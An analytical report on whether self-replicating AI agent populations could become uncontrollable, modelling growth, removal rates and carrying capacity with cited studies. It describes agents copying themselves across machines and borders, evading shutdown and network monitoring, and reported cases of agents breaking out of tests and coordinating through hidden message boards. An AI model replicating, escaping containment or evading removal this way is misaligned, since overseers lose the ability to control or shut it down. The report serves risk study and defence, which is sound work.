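# Could a self-replicating AI population become uncontrollable, and what would limit its growth?

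## What a self-replicating AI population is, and what "uncontrollable" means

A self-replicating AI population is a group of AI agents that grows because its members copy themselves. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. It is a replicator if it can set up a working copy of itself on another machine and that copy can do the same. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses "self-replication" more loosely. It also counts duplicating a file on one computer, although it rates copying to a second machine as much more complex and more relevant to risk. A duplicate on the same computer adds no computing power, and a copy that cannot copy itself produces no further generations, so neither can start a population.

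The damage would depend on what the copies did with their machines. The announcement of *RepliBench*, a set of replication tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in 2025, gives a range from a nuisance on the level of a bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks. A population could start with a person who releases a replicator on purpose or with an agent that escapes on its own initiative, and the arithmetic of growth is the same in both cases. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the safety group Palisade Research, treats both as threats.

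The idea of a self-replicating machine is much older than AI agents. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what logical organisation is sufficient for an automaton to reproduce itself. Without using a computer, he designed a pattern on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, that builds a copy of itself from a description it carries and then copies the description as well. Arthur Burks completed von Neumann's book on the subject in 1966, after von Neumann's death. The design showed that a machine can reproduce, but not how far its descendants would get against attempts to remove them, since nobody was trying to remove the copies from the grid. The current concern got its name when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed testing AI agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating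 Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). An agent with this capability can make money, buy computing power, install its own weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and software on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. They did not require that the agent be able to steal its weights from its developer, because the weights might leak or a thief might take them. They were concerned that nobody can easily bound what a system might do with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". OpenAI and Anthropic both later listed autonomous replication in versions of their safety frameworks as a capability that calls for safeguards.

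### Two kinds of replicator

An agent consists of a model, which produces its decisions, and a much smaller set of software, instructions and stored memory that gives the model a task and a character. A self-replicating agent can copy both parts or only the smaller one.

A weight-copying replicator copies its model's weights to the new machine, or downloads them again from a public site, and runs them there. Downloading them requires an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only weight-copying as self-replication, because its definition requires a complete replica, with weights, application code and the environment needed to run them, set up without human supervision.

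A hosted-model replicator copies its instructions, memory and software, but not the model. Each copy sends its requests to a model that a company runs on its own servers. The fullest description of this kind of replicator is *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong. It discusses agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that had become very popular in the preceding weeks. OpenClaw agents differ from one another only in a handful of text files totalling about 50 kilobytes, and the rest of the software is free to download. Even with a generous allowance for history and to-do lists, eggsyntax estimates the total at about one megabyte, compared with roughly a terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters. Over a slow home connection that uploads ten megabits a second, the megabyte would take about a second to send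 and the weights would take more than nine days.

The gap narrows for small models. At the same numerical precision, the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model take up 18 gigabytes, which would take about four hours to transfer on that connection. Zhou and Freeman (2026) worry about models of this size in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study of replication on household devices such as television boxes.

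A hosted-model replicator is lightweight, but every decision a copy makes passes through a company's servers, and the company can refuse the request. In March 2026 eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could sustain a long-running agent, which gave a few companies a powerful way to intervene. But a company has to notice the agent first, and an agent that does nothing egregious looks like any other web application that calls a language model. The agent can also switch to another company, or to an open-weight model running on a machine it controls. If it switches to an open-weight model in this way, it becomes a weight-copying replicator, and no model company can cut it off. For this reason *Personality Self-Replicators* treats the two threats as separate for now but likely to merge as models improve. Until then, eggsyntax expects hosted-model replicators to arrive sooner,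 because they need less skill, and to do less harm, more like computer viruses than a takeover.

### The copying cycle

Both kinds go through the same cycle. The agent obtains computing power, places a copy of itself there, starts the copy and keeps it running, and the copy then repeats these steps. End-to-end replication means completing every step in one run without human help.

The UK AI Security Institute divides the abilities involved slightly differently: obtaining the model's weights, deploying onto new computers, obtaining money or computing resources, and persisting on the new machines while avoiding a return to human control. A replicator that uses a hosted model doesn't need the first. The institute tests parts of each ability separately. It takes failure on some of these tests as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but it doesn't take success on all of them as proof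 that a model can, because the model might still fail to combine the parts. For example, an agent that succeeds at each of four independent steps 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time.

Obtaining computing power, placing the copy and starting it determine how quickly new copies appear, and keeping it running determines how long each one lasts. The population's size depends on both and on the room available.

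### Four quantities that govern growth

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy makes before it is removed. If each copy makes a new one every four days on average and survives for ten days, R is 2.5. Epidemiologists use the same number for infections, and *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that researchers have long modelled malicious software as an epidemic.

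The doubling time is how long a population takes to double when nothing limits its growth. Zhou and Freeman suggest a matter of days for a replicator on household devices. If every copy makes a new one every four days on average, the population doubles in a little under three days, because the new copies also make copies.

The removal rate is the share of existing copies shut down per unit of time. To keep this rate constant, defenders have to remove more copies as the population grows. A team that can clean 1,000 infected machines a day removes 10% of a population of 10,000 each day, but only 0.1% of a population of a million.

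The carrying capacity is the largest population that the reachable computers, money and power can support. For instance, a replicator that could run only on cheap television boxes could never outnumber the boxes within its reach, but there may be many of them. CyberScoop reported that Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's command), took over more than two million unofficial Android TV devices. A population that started with one copy and doubled in just under three days would reach two million after 21 doublings, or about two months.

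R determines whether the population tends to grow or shrink. A single founder leaves on average R copies in the next generation, R × R in the one after, and Rⁿ in the nth. If R is 2.5, the fifth generation has about 98 members on average. If R is 0.625, it has about 0.1 members on average, because nearly all lineages, each made up of a founder and all its descendants, have ended by then. When R is below 1, the expected number of copies that ever exist in a lineage, including the founder, is 1/(1 − R). The table keeps the copying rate at one new copy every four days and changes only the removal rate.

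| Removal rate | Average life of a copy | R | Expected course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a day | 10 days | 2.5 | Doubles about every 4.6 days |
| 25% a day | 4 days | 1 | Holds level on average |
| 40% a day | 2.5 days | 0.625 | Dies out after fewer than three copies per founder |

These figures are averages, and chance matters a good deal while the population is small. If copying and removal happen at random at steady rates, a single founder's lineage with R above 1 still dies out with probability 1/R. At an R of 2.5, that probability is 40% for one founder, while the chance that three independent founders' lineages all die out is about 6%. An R below 1 does not guarantee that the population disappears, because new founders may keep arriving. With the last row's numbers and one new escape a day, six or seven copies would be running at any given time, indefinitely.

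R also changes as a population spreads. The population takes the easiest machines first, defenders learn, and free machines become scarce, all of which lower R. Cooperation among agents could raise it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration creates a threshold population for takeoff, so a group too small to grow could grow if it were larger. An R measured in a laboratory or in the first week of an outbreak is therefore weak evidence about R a month later.

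### Three senses of "uncontrollable"

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built RepliBench, call "uncontrollable autonomous replication" a critical safety risk. "Uncontrollable" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

A population may be uncontrollable because it grows even when defenders do everything they are able and willing to do. R stays above 1, and only the carrying capacity stops the growth. In the example above, defenders face this situation if they can manage 10% a day but need more than 25%.

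The population may instead stop growing and still be impossible to eliminate. Suppose each copying attempt lands on a random machine and fails if that machine already holds a copy. A population that starts with an R of 2.5 then levels off at 60% of carrying capacity, where each copy on average just replaces itself. The total stays the same even though defenders remove copies every day. A population can also persist if a small remnant survives a clean-up and regrows. As a precedent, eggsyntax cites Emotet, a family of malicious software. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again. People ran Emotet, so it returned partly because the criminals persisted, and not only because the program did. A reader who replied to the post compared the problem to antibiotic resistance, saying that measures that remove only some of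 the replicators leave behind the ones best able to survive those measures, and may be worse than doing nothing.

In the remaining sense, a population is uncontrollable if it could be eliminated, but only by measures no one is willing to take. A company could stop every hosted-model replicator that depends on its model by taking the model offline, but all its paying customers would lose access too. Owners could eliminate a population running on two million television boxes by throwing the boxes away. Whether anyone would take such measures depends on how much harm the copies are doing, so a population that is only a nuisance might last longer than a dangerous one.

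*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that once an agent is replicating outside the infrastructure it started on, "there is no single off switch". A population with no single off switch can still be controllable in all three senses if many separate removals add up to a high enough removal rate. The same passage describes a population that no one can "easily" shut down, which is a claim about how much effort a shutdown would take. From here on, this report specifies the sense of "uncontrollable" wherever the difference matters.

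In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, believes the world is fast approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, replies in the same article that researchers have tested replication in environments "like soft jelly" and that even moderate monitoring in a real company could make the results look far less frightening. Sceptics in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that the largest models are too big to move unnoticed and too demanding to run on most of the machines they might reach.

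## The case that growth would outrun any response

The prediction that nobody could shut down a rogue AI depends on how fast it can copy itself compared with how fast defenders can respond. Every copy can make further copies, so the number of new ones each day rises with the number already running. Defenders start with a limited number of people and tools, and they usually start late. On this view, a population that survives its first few weeks will be making copies faster than anyone can find and remove them.

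### The exponential argument

Let b be the copying rate, the average number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and let d be the removal rate per day. If both stay constant, the expected population after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

where N₀ is the number of copies at the start and e is about 2.718. The population grows if b is larger than d and shrinks if d is larger than b, and b divided by d is the reproduction number, R. *Ecology of AI Agents* reaches the same equation by counting attempts. There, b is the chance that an attempt to add copies succeeds, times the average number of copies that a success adds, divided by the time an attempt takes.

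The table illustrates the growth of a replicator with a doubling time of three days, which fits the "days" that Zhou and Freeman suggest for household devices. Each copy makes a new one every 4.3 days on average, so b is about 0.23. The table starts with one copy on day 0 and assumes nobody removes any.

| Day | Copies | New copies per day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 | 7 |
| 30 | about 1,000 | about 240 |
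| 45 | about 33,000 | about 7,600 |
| 60 | about 1 million | about 240,000 |

To stop this growth, defenders have to push d above 23% a day. At that continuous rate, they would shut down about 21% of any group of copies within 24 hours, and the average copy would survive 4.3 days. They would have to remove about 240 copies a day at day 30 and 240,000 a day at day 60.

In two weeks this population grows about 25-fold, from 1,000 copies on day 30 to 26,000 on day 44. Suppose again that defenders can clean 1,000 machines a day. They finish in a little over a day if they start on day 30. If they wait until day 44, the copies are already making 6,000 new ones a day, and the defenders keep falling further behind. To catch up, they would have to start before about day 36, when the population passes 4,300 and begins to add more than 1,000 copies a day.

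This result depends on the cap of 1,000 machines a day. If software did the cleaning and could remove 46% of the copies a day however many there were, the population would halve every three days. Reducing it to one copy would take 30 days from 1,000 copies and 44 days from 26,000. The two-week delay would allow more damage, but the defenders would still win. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the response can grow along with the population.

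Some evidence suggests that defenders would start late. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* compares the 30 to 60 minutes that one replication took in Palisade's tests with the ten days that the security firm Mandiant reported as the median time a company takes to detect an intrusion. If half of the copies in the three-day example were still running after ten days, d would be about 7% a day and R about 3.3. The population would double every 4.3 days, and one copy would become a million in about twelve weeks. But this assumes that defenders learn nothing from earlier discoveries. If the first few taught them what to look for, they would find later copies sooner.

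Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from the success rates and copying times it measured. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that one simulated run with Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. If the run began with one copy, the population doubled about every 53 minutes, and growth would stop only if copies lasted less than 76 minutes on average. Palisade calls the number an upper limit. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and its success rates come from tests in which the machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack. Palisade thinks finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, and the simulator leaves out that step.

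### What an AI agent adds to the arithmetic

Rabbits and ordinary computer worms follow the same formula at first, then run into limits. Anyone who expects AI agents to spread further needs a reason to think that b would stay high for longer.

Growth might outrun any response partly because an agent may be able to use machines that nobody prepared it for. Zhou and Freeman think this distinguishes it from other malicious software, and in their tests a nine-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. If that ability holds up outside the laboratory, the agent can use more machines, and a manufacturer that fixes a flaw in one product will block access to only some of them.

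Copies can also learn from earlier copies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that small models in the same study left notes for their successors, and success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If the success rate of the whole cycle improved that much, b would nearly double, other things being equal. But the notes helped with only one task, and a spreading population would also use up the machines that are easiest to spread to.

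Better models raise b too. In Palisade's tests, the share of runs that ended in a working copy rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If each attempt took as long and each success added as many copies as before, b would have risen more than 13-fold in nine months. Since the targets were easy, the factor for real networks could be very different. But a removal rate high enough for this year's models may be too low for next year's, and a population can switch to a newer model.

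Collaboration can also allow a large group to grow when a small one would shrink. *Ecology of AI Agents* models a group that works together on each attempt, so its chance of success rises with its size. The group grows if that chance exceeds a threshold, which is the fraction of copies lost during an attempt divided by the number of copies a success adds per existing copy. In the paper's worked example, the threshold is 20%, and a group of 16 shrinks because it succeeds only 10% of the time. Each doubling of the group cuts the probability of failure by about 2.4%, so it takes almost five doublings to bring that probability from 90% down to 80%. A group of more than about 463 therefore grows, even though the individual agents are no more capable. A laboratory that tested only groups of up to 16 agents would have concluded that the population could not grow.

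The paper presents this as a toy theory, and the numbers in the example are not measurements. It also assumes that the share of copies lost does not rise with the population, although a group of 463 might well attract more attention than one of 16. Even so, the paper identifies a real gap in the data. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover teams of at most 16.

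The unauthorised population can grow without limit even while R stays below 1. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, describes a hypothetical company that lets its coding agents copy themselves to divide up large jobs. A small fraction of the agents start replicating outside the permitted environment, and monitoring catches these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Every unauthorised lineage therefore dies out. But if the authorised population keeps expanding, it supplies ever more founders of new lineages, and the expected number of unauthorised copies has no upper bound. In the earlier example with an R of 0.625, one escape a day kept six or seven copies running. If the daily number of escapes doubled every six months, about 6,700 copies would be running after five years. The growth would come from the legitimate use of AI, so removing unauthorised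 copies faster would lower the total but not stop it growing.

Cadotte also proves that a population can grow when defenders alternate between two sets of controls, even if either set alone would wipe it out. Suppose, for example, that under the first set, a copy on a rented server can make two copies on household devices, but household copies cannot reproduce. Under the second set, a household copy can make two server copies, but server copies cannot reproduce. Either set alone ends the population within two generations. If defenders switch sets every generation, starting with a server copy under the first set, the population doubles each time. Real defenders are very unlikely to switch with this exact timing, but the example shows that if they measure R under one set of controls, they may not be able to predict what happens when the controls change.

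### Why removal might not keep up

METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. According to Palisade's paper, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat, although METR decided not to prioritise it. Evading shutdown is the part that affects d, and later statements of the view have mostly been about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR, argues that once an AI can replicate reliably, monitoring requests to a company's model and shutting down servers both stop working, because the AI could spread across the world's infrastructure and hide its activity.

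Palisade's paper cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute showing that measured self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* still described a wide gap. GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take about two hours and 17 minutes with 50% success, while autonomous replication was estimated to require completing tasks that take weeks. Palisade's paper cites a later METR finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would have reached about 36 hours, a little under a working week, by December 2026.

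Anthropic and OpenAI have both relaxed their policies on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety framework at first listed it as a capability that triggers the third tier of safeguards. The second version, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that does not by itself require those safeguards, and the third version, in 2026, dropped it from the thresholds for that tier. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. People who think that growth would outrun any response would see this as the wrong time to relax, because it is easiest to act before the first copy exists.

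Palisade's paper, from May 2026, gives the most detailed reasons to expect a low removal rate. The agents in its tests moved and installed their copies differently from run to run, so there is no single pattern to search for. A defender could notice unusual use of graphics processors or very large file transfers, but companies that work with AI also transfer large models routinely. Palisade also doubts that people investigating incidents by hand could keep up with a population that makes a copy in under an hour.

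Borders add to the delay. In one Palisade run, an agent that started in Canada placed copies in the United States, Finland and India. The Decoder reports that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region, and that Palisade expects a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut such an agent down. A removal order in one country is not directly enforceable in another, so the removal rate for the whole population depends partly on the slowest country. Copies that survive in just one country can spread back to the others.

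Zhou and Freeman, writing for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in October 2026, expect a replicator on household devices to be slow but hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". Nolan contrasts such a replicator with the largest models, some of which may have more than five trillion parameters. These models have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off. No company controls where a small open-weight model runs, and the owner of a household device such as a television box has no security team.

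As a rough calculation, suppose that a copy on a television box lasts until the owner throws the box away, after three years on average. The removal rate would be about 0.09% a day, and with a doubling time of three days R would start at about 250. This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that a restart does not clear the copy, that the manufacturer never sends out a fix and that no internet provider blocks the traffic. A restart, a fix or a block could each remove many copies at once without the owners doing anything.

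Some people who take the threat seriously think the response would also have to come from AI agents. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, discusses a study of an AI worm and predicts agents that live off other people's infrastructure and replicate beyond human control. It suggests that people may need to release their own agents onto the internet as "white blood cells". This implies that a response by hand would be too slow. But defending agents could also multiply as the threat grew, and then the fixed limit on daily removals, on which the arithmetic above largely depends, would no longer apply.

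### A scenario with dates

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario on the Alignment Forum, adds dates and population counts to the argument. It branches off from *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, and follows "rogue AIs", meaning self-replicating systems that run without human oversight.

In the scenario, a developer builds the first AI able to replicate across rented computers in early 2026. About six months later, somebody openly releases a model capable enough to do the same. Some people run it carelessly, and others send it out with a mission and some cryptocurrency to start with. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 instances, of which 70% exist to make money, 20% to wage cyberwarfare and 3% to cause destruction, while 7% have other goals. The moneymakers dominate because their owners gave them funds and because they spend most of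 their income on more computing power. Governments form teams to hunt the instances down, starting with the most harmful, but could eliminate them all only by closing most data centres, which would cost too much. In early 2027 a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the population, which reaches about a million, then 1.7 million by the middle of the year.

These counts imply much slower growth than the three-day example. Going from one copy in June to 100,000 in November would take a doubling about every nine days, and the scenario's pace is slower still because its first wave starts with many copies. The tenfold increase by about April 2027 takes a doubling every six weeks. After that, growth slows to a doubling roughly every three months. The population in the scenario therefore grows more and more slowly under constant attack, rather than keeping up its early pace until it has used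 up every machine it can reach. Governments could eliminate it only by a measure they are unwilling to take.

Palisade's paper puts the rent for a single processor able to run its smaller models at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, 100,000 instances would cost $2.4 million to $4.8 million a day, or roughly $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and more to pay for another copy. If copies could do so reliably, they could expand by renting processors instead of breaking into computers, and stronger passwords would not slow them down. But they would be competing with one another for the same income.

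November 2026 has passed, and as of early December nobody appears to have publicly reported a self-replicating AI population of any size outside a test, let alone one of 100,000. In May, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly knew of no case in which anyone had made locally run language models self-replicate "in the wild", according to Landymore's Futurism article, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In October, *Ecology of AI Agents* described its takeoff as a prediction made before anyone had observed one. Zhou and Freeman wrote the same month, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

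In the closest public cases, agents broke out of their tests, but no one has reported that they founded a growing population. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents shared discoveries on a message board they had set up inside the company's systems, and they coordinated attacks on outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to at least twelve more websites. Some of these served as hidden message boards, but leaving messages on a website does not install a copy of the agent there. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, which uses the Hugging Face attack as its main example, says that AI agents have now broken out of containment and into other systems, but still classes "full escape" as hypothetical.

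Real models had come closer to the scenario in capability than in numbers. By May 2026 open-weight models had completed the copying cycle against easy targets in Palisade's laboratory. By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had spread to all eight simulated devices in four of Anthropic's five trials, although the devices required no login. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer, whom Nolan quotes, said that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Copying itself onto an open device is much easier for a model than earning its rent and evading government teams, so the condition that sets off the scenario's first wave may not have been met yet.

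The lack of reports of such a population is strong evidence that the scenario's date was wrong, because 100,000 instances running scams and cyberattacks would hardly have gone unnoticed, and in the scenario itself they cause a brief public panic. It is weaker evidence that no rogue copies exist, since a few hundred quiet ones might escape notice. It is also little evidence of what would happen after a capable replicator got loose, which is what the exponential argument is about.

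### The premises

The formula itself is not in dispute. For the population to outrun any response, all of the following have to be true as well.

1. Agents can complete the copying cycle on real machines that nobody prepared for them, including the work of finding those machines, and so can their copies. If they can't, b is close to zero outside the laboratory.
2. Somebody releases a replicator, or one escapes, often enough for at least one lineage to survive its first few generations. Palisade's paper says that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, so for now a deliberate release looks like the easier route.
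3. The copies go on copying. A lineage stalls if its members break down, lose their instructions or spend their time on something else.
4. The reachable machines, money and power can support far more copies than defenders can deal with. In the example above, with defenders who can clean 1,000 machines a day, the carrying capacity would have to be well above 4,300.
5. Defenders find copies late, and cannot speed up removal as fast as the population grows, so d stays below b until the population is very large.
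6. Defenders cannot stop many copies with one action, for example by withdrawing a model or fixing a flaw that all the copies depend on, and they cannot use the copies they catch to find the rest.
7. Governments, companies and owners do not take drastic measures in time, such as closing data centres or disconnecting a whole class of devices.

A more modest conclusion, that a small population persists indefinitely, needs little more than a steady supply of new replicators.

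## The case that such a population would stay small or be contained

Each new copy takes up some of the available machines, so exponential growth stops once the population has filled those it can reach, even if nobody fights it. Sceptics of runaway growth argue that this would happen early, because few machines can run a capable model, moving a model around attracts attention, computing power costs money, and defenders have AI too.

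### Growth with a ceiling

The logistic equation adds a ceiling to exponential growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of copies, dN/dt is the number of copies gained per day, r is the early growth rate and K is the carrying capacity. The part in brackets is the share of the capacity that is still free. While N is tiny, that share is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially. At half of K, each copy adds new ones at half the early rate, and at K growth stops. If nobody removes copies, r equals the copying rate b. Removing copies at a steady rate d slows growth and lowers the level at which it stops from K to K × (1 − d/b).

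The size of the Kimwolf botnet gives a rough value for K. In their study of household devices, Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, networked them and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the researchers then imagined an AI worm on about two million devices, Kimwolf's peak size. In groups of 15, those devices would hold about 133,000 copies of the model.

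The table starts with one copy, uses the same three-day doubling time as before and assumes that nobody removes any copies.

| Day | Copies with no ceiling | Copies with a ceiling of 133,000 | Daily gain with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 230 |
| 45 | about 33,000 | about 26,000 | about 4,900 |
| 51 | about 131,000 | about 66,000 | about 7,700 |
| 60 | about 1 million | about 118,000 | about 3,100 |
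| 75 | about 34 million | about 133,000 | about 120 |

Without a ceiling, the population would pass 131,000 after 17 doublings, or 51 days. A ceiling would slow this growth because free machines would become harder to find. The population would then be at only half its capacity on day 51 and would reach 90% around day 61.

With the ceiling, the population gains at most 7,700 copies a day. Defenders who could stop more than that every day would win however late they started, whereas without a ceiling they would face 240,000 new copies daily by day 60. The ceiling helps weaker defenders much less. If they can stop only 1,000 copies a day, they have to start before the population passes about 4,500, compared with 4,300 without a ceiling. If defenders shut down half of a full population in one operation and then stopped, it would be back at 90% of capacity in under ten days.

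### What 133,000 slow copies could do

The population's total computing power would be small. 量子位 puts it at 80,000 tokens per second, equal to about 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip that data centres use for AI. Renting 40 of them at $2 an hour each would cost less than $2,000 a day. Even that estimate seems too high, since 133,000 groups at the measured 0.39 tokens per second each would produce only about 52,000 tokens per second, equal to about 26 H100s. The article does not explain the difference.

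The real figure might be even lower. The 15 boxes shared one local network, but few homes have that many, so most groups would have to link boxes in different homes over the internet, where each exchange takes longer.

Slow token generation also slows replication. At 0.39 tokens per second, a copy produces about 34,000 tokens a day. For the population to double every three days, each copy has to make a new one every 4.3 days on average, so it can use about 146,000 tokens per successful replication, including failed attempts. If each success took a million tokens, the population would double only about every three weeks, and 17 doublings would take almost a year. Nobody has published a measurement of how many tokens a success would take outside the laboratory, so the three-day doubling time could be much too short for this hardware.

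People who worry about such a population can accept all of this and still object that the harm a botnet can do doesn't depend on how fast its AI runs. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Kimwolf as a relay for malicious traffic and a source of abnormally large denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with data. These attacks depend on the number of devices and their internet connections. Kimwolf did this without running a language model on any of its boxes, and 133,000 slow copies controlling two million devices could presumably do the same.

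The ceiling would also rise if a capable model fitted on a single device. The same two million devices would then hold two million copies, and reaching that number would take only four more doublings, or 12 days. The 133,000 figure is therefore an estimate for one model on one class of device in 2026.

### Capable models and the machines they need

In *Import AI 432*, published a year before Anthropic's study, Jack Clark (2025) discusses a prototype from the security company Dreadnode, malware that uses AI models already on the victim's computer. Clark argues that language models are so large and need so much computing power that self-replicating AI malware would have to depend on the machines it infects. It could therefore spread only to machines that can support it. Clark hopes such prototypes will push people to quarantine the AI systems on their devices so that malware cannot use them.

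Machines that can run a strong model are fairly scarce, and the plentiful ones can run only weak models. Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 could spread through a simplified network, but it installed a much weaker model, with eight billion parameters, on each device. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere. Only models too big for a television box could complete the copying cycle, because smaller ones made too many mistakes.

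Saxton tried an even smaller model at home, with one billion parameters. It ran on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as each of Anthropic's boxes. Saxton gave it three rules and a list of three household devices it was allowed to control. The model followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal trial, and a replicator would probably use a larger model. But copying takes many consecutive steps, and an agent that invents equipment will not complete many of them.

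Access to a larger model does not necessarily help a small one. According to 量子位, Zhou and Freeman gave a nine-billion-parameter model access to Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser, but this made no difference because the small model could not come up with useful questions. Notes from earlier copies helped it far more.

The main reply to objections based on what small models cannot yet do is that these models keep improving, so the objections will weaken over time. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's projection that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their current pace. The objections would still weaken if the projection were off by a year or two.

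Larger models can also spread among machines with powerful enough hardware. A University of Toronto group, with collaborators at Cambridge, the Vector Institute and the software company ServiceNow, built the prototype worm that Import AI discussed in August. It runs its model on the graphics processors of the computers it infects, and uses the model to work out how to infect more. For this kind of replicator, K is the number of reachable machines with a suitable processor. There are far fewer of these than television boxes, but each copy would run much faster.

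The variety of machines on the internet is another obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, causing damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security firm iVerify, considered such a takeover nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet has so many different networks and technologies. This variety would hinder agents that can set themselves up on unfamiliar hardware less than it hinders ordinary worms. Dhamani's objection still seems right about the entire internet, but a population could occupy a tiny part of it and still be impossible to eliminate.

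### Traffic that gives copies away

An AI that replicates by copying its weights has to move its model, or download it again, every time it reproduces, and even a compressed model with several billion parameters takes up gigabytes. According to 量子位, one defence Zhou and Freeman discuss is network monitoring, which should detect a television box that suddenly starts sending and receiving gigabytes of data over and over. An ordinary worm can be small enough to avoid this kind of detection.

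Traffic volume alone is an unreliable sign of infection, since people also use television boxes to stream video. Detecting an infected box only helps if somebody then disconnects or cleans it, which internet providers can do. Quarantine by providers cleaned up 92% of infections with Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, in 14 days, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився сам поширюватися між смарт-телевізорами та роботами-пилососами* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study.

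That pace works out at a removal rate of about 18% a day. Stopping the growth of a population that doubles every three days would take 23% a day, so 18% would only slow it, stretching the doubling time to two weeks. If other measures removed a further 6% a day, the population would shrink. The 18% is probably too optimistic for a population spread around the world, because it applies only where providers isolate infected customers, and some would do nothing.

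A hosted-model replicator avoids these large transfers, but the company that runs its model can watch for it instead.

### Paying for computing power

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that defenders have a clear means of restraining a swarm of AI agents, which they have never had with a botnet. He said an ordinary botnet hijacks devices and then costs little to run, while a swarm needs models and computing power for as long as it operates. If the agents use a commercial model, the company that provides it can monitor them and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

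If copies have to rent their machines, their total income limits how many can run. Suppose each copy pays $1 an hour for a processor, or $24 a day, and the whole population can earn at most $1 million a day from scams and paid work. That income supports about 42,000 copies, even if more processors are available to rent. Additional copies would take income from the existing ones, and any copies that could not pay would lose their machines without any action by defenders.

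Replicators can avoid paying rent by stealing computing power, as the Toronto group's worm does by using its victims' processors and electricity. Lee's argument therefore applies fully to replicators that rent machines but only partly to those that steal them. However, owners have a reason to investigate when their processors slow down or their electricity bills rise, so copies that steal computing power probably face a higher removal rate than copies that pay for it.

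Commercial control over models is also weaker than Lee's description suggests, because attackers can switch models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen malicious users move to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. Those users then had to find their own computing power, so the safeguards did raise their costs.

### Defenders who also have AI

If agents can find and attack weak machines, defenders can use similar agents to find and repair those machines first, and they could expand this effort as the threat grows. Defenders may also find attacks by AI agents familiar. Sabin concludes that AI is making cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more capable, but that defenders already know the tactics well.

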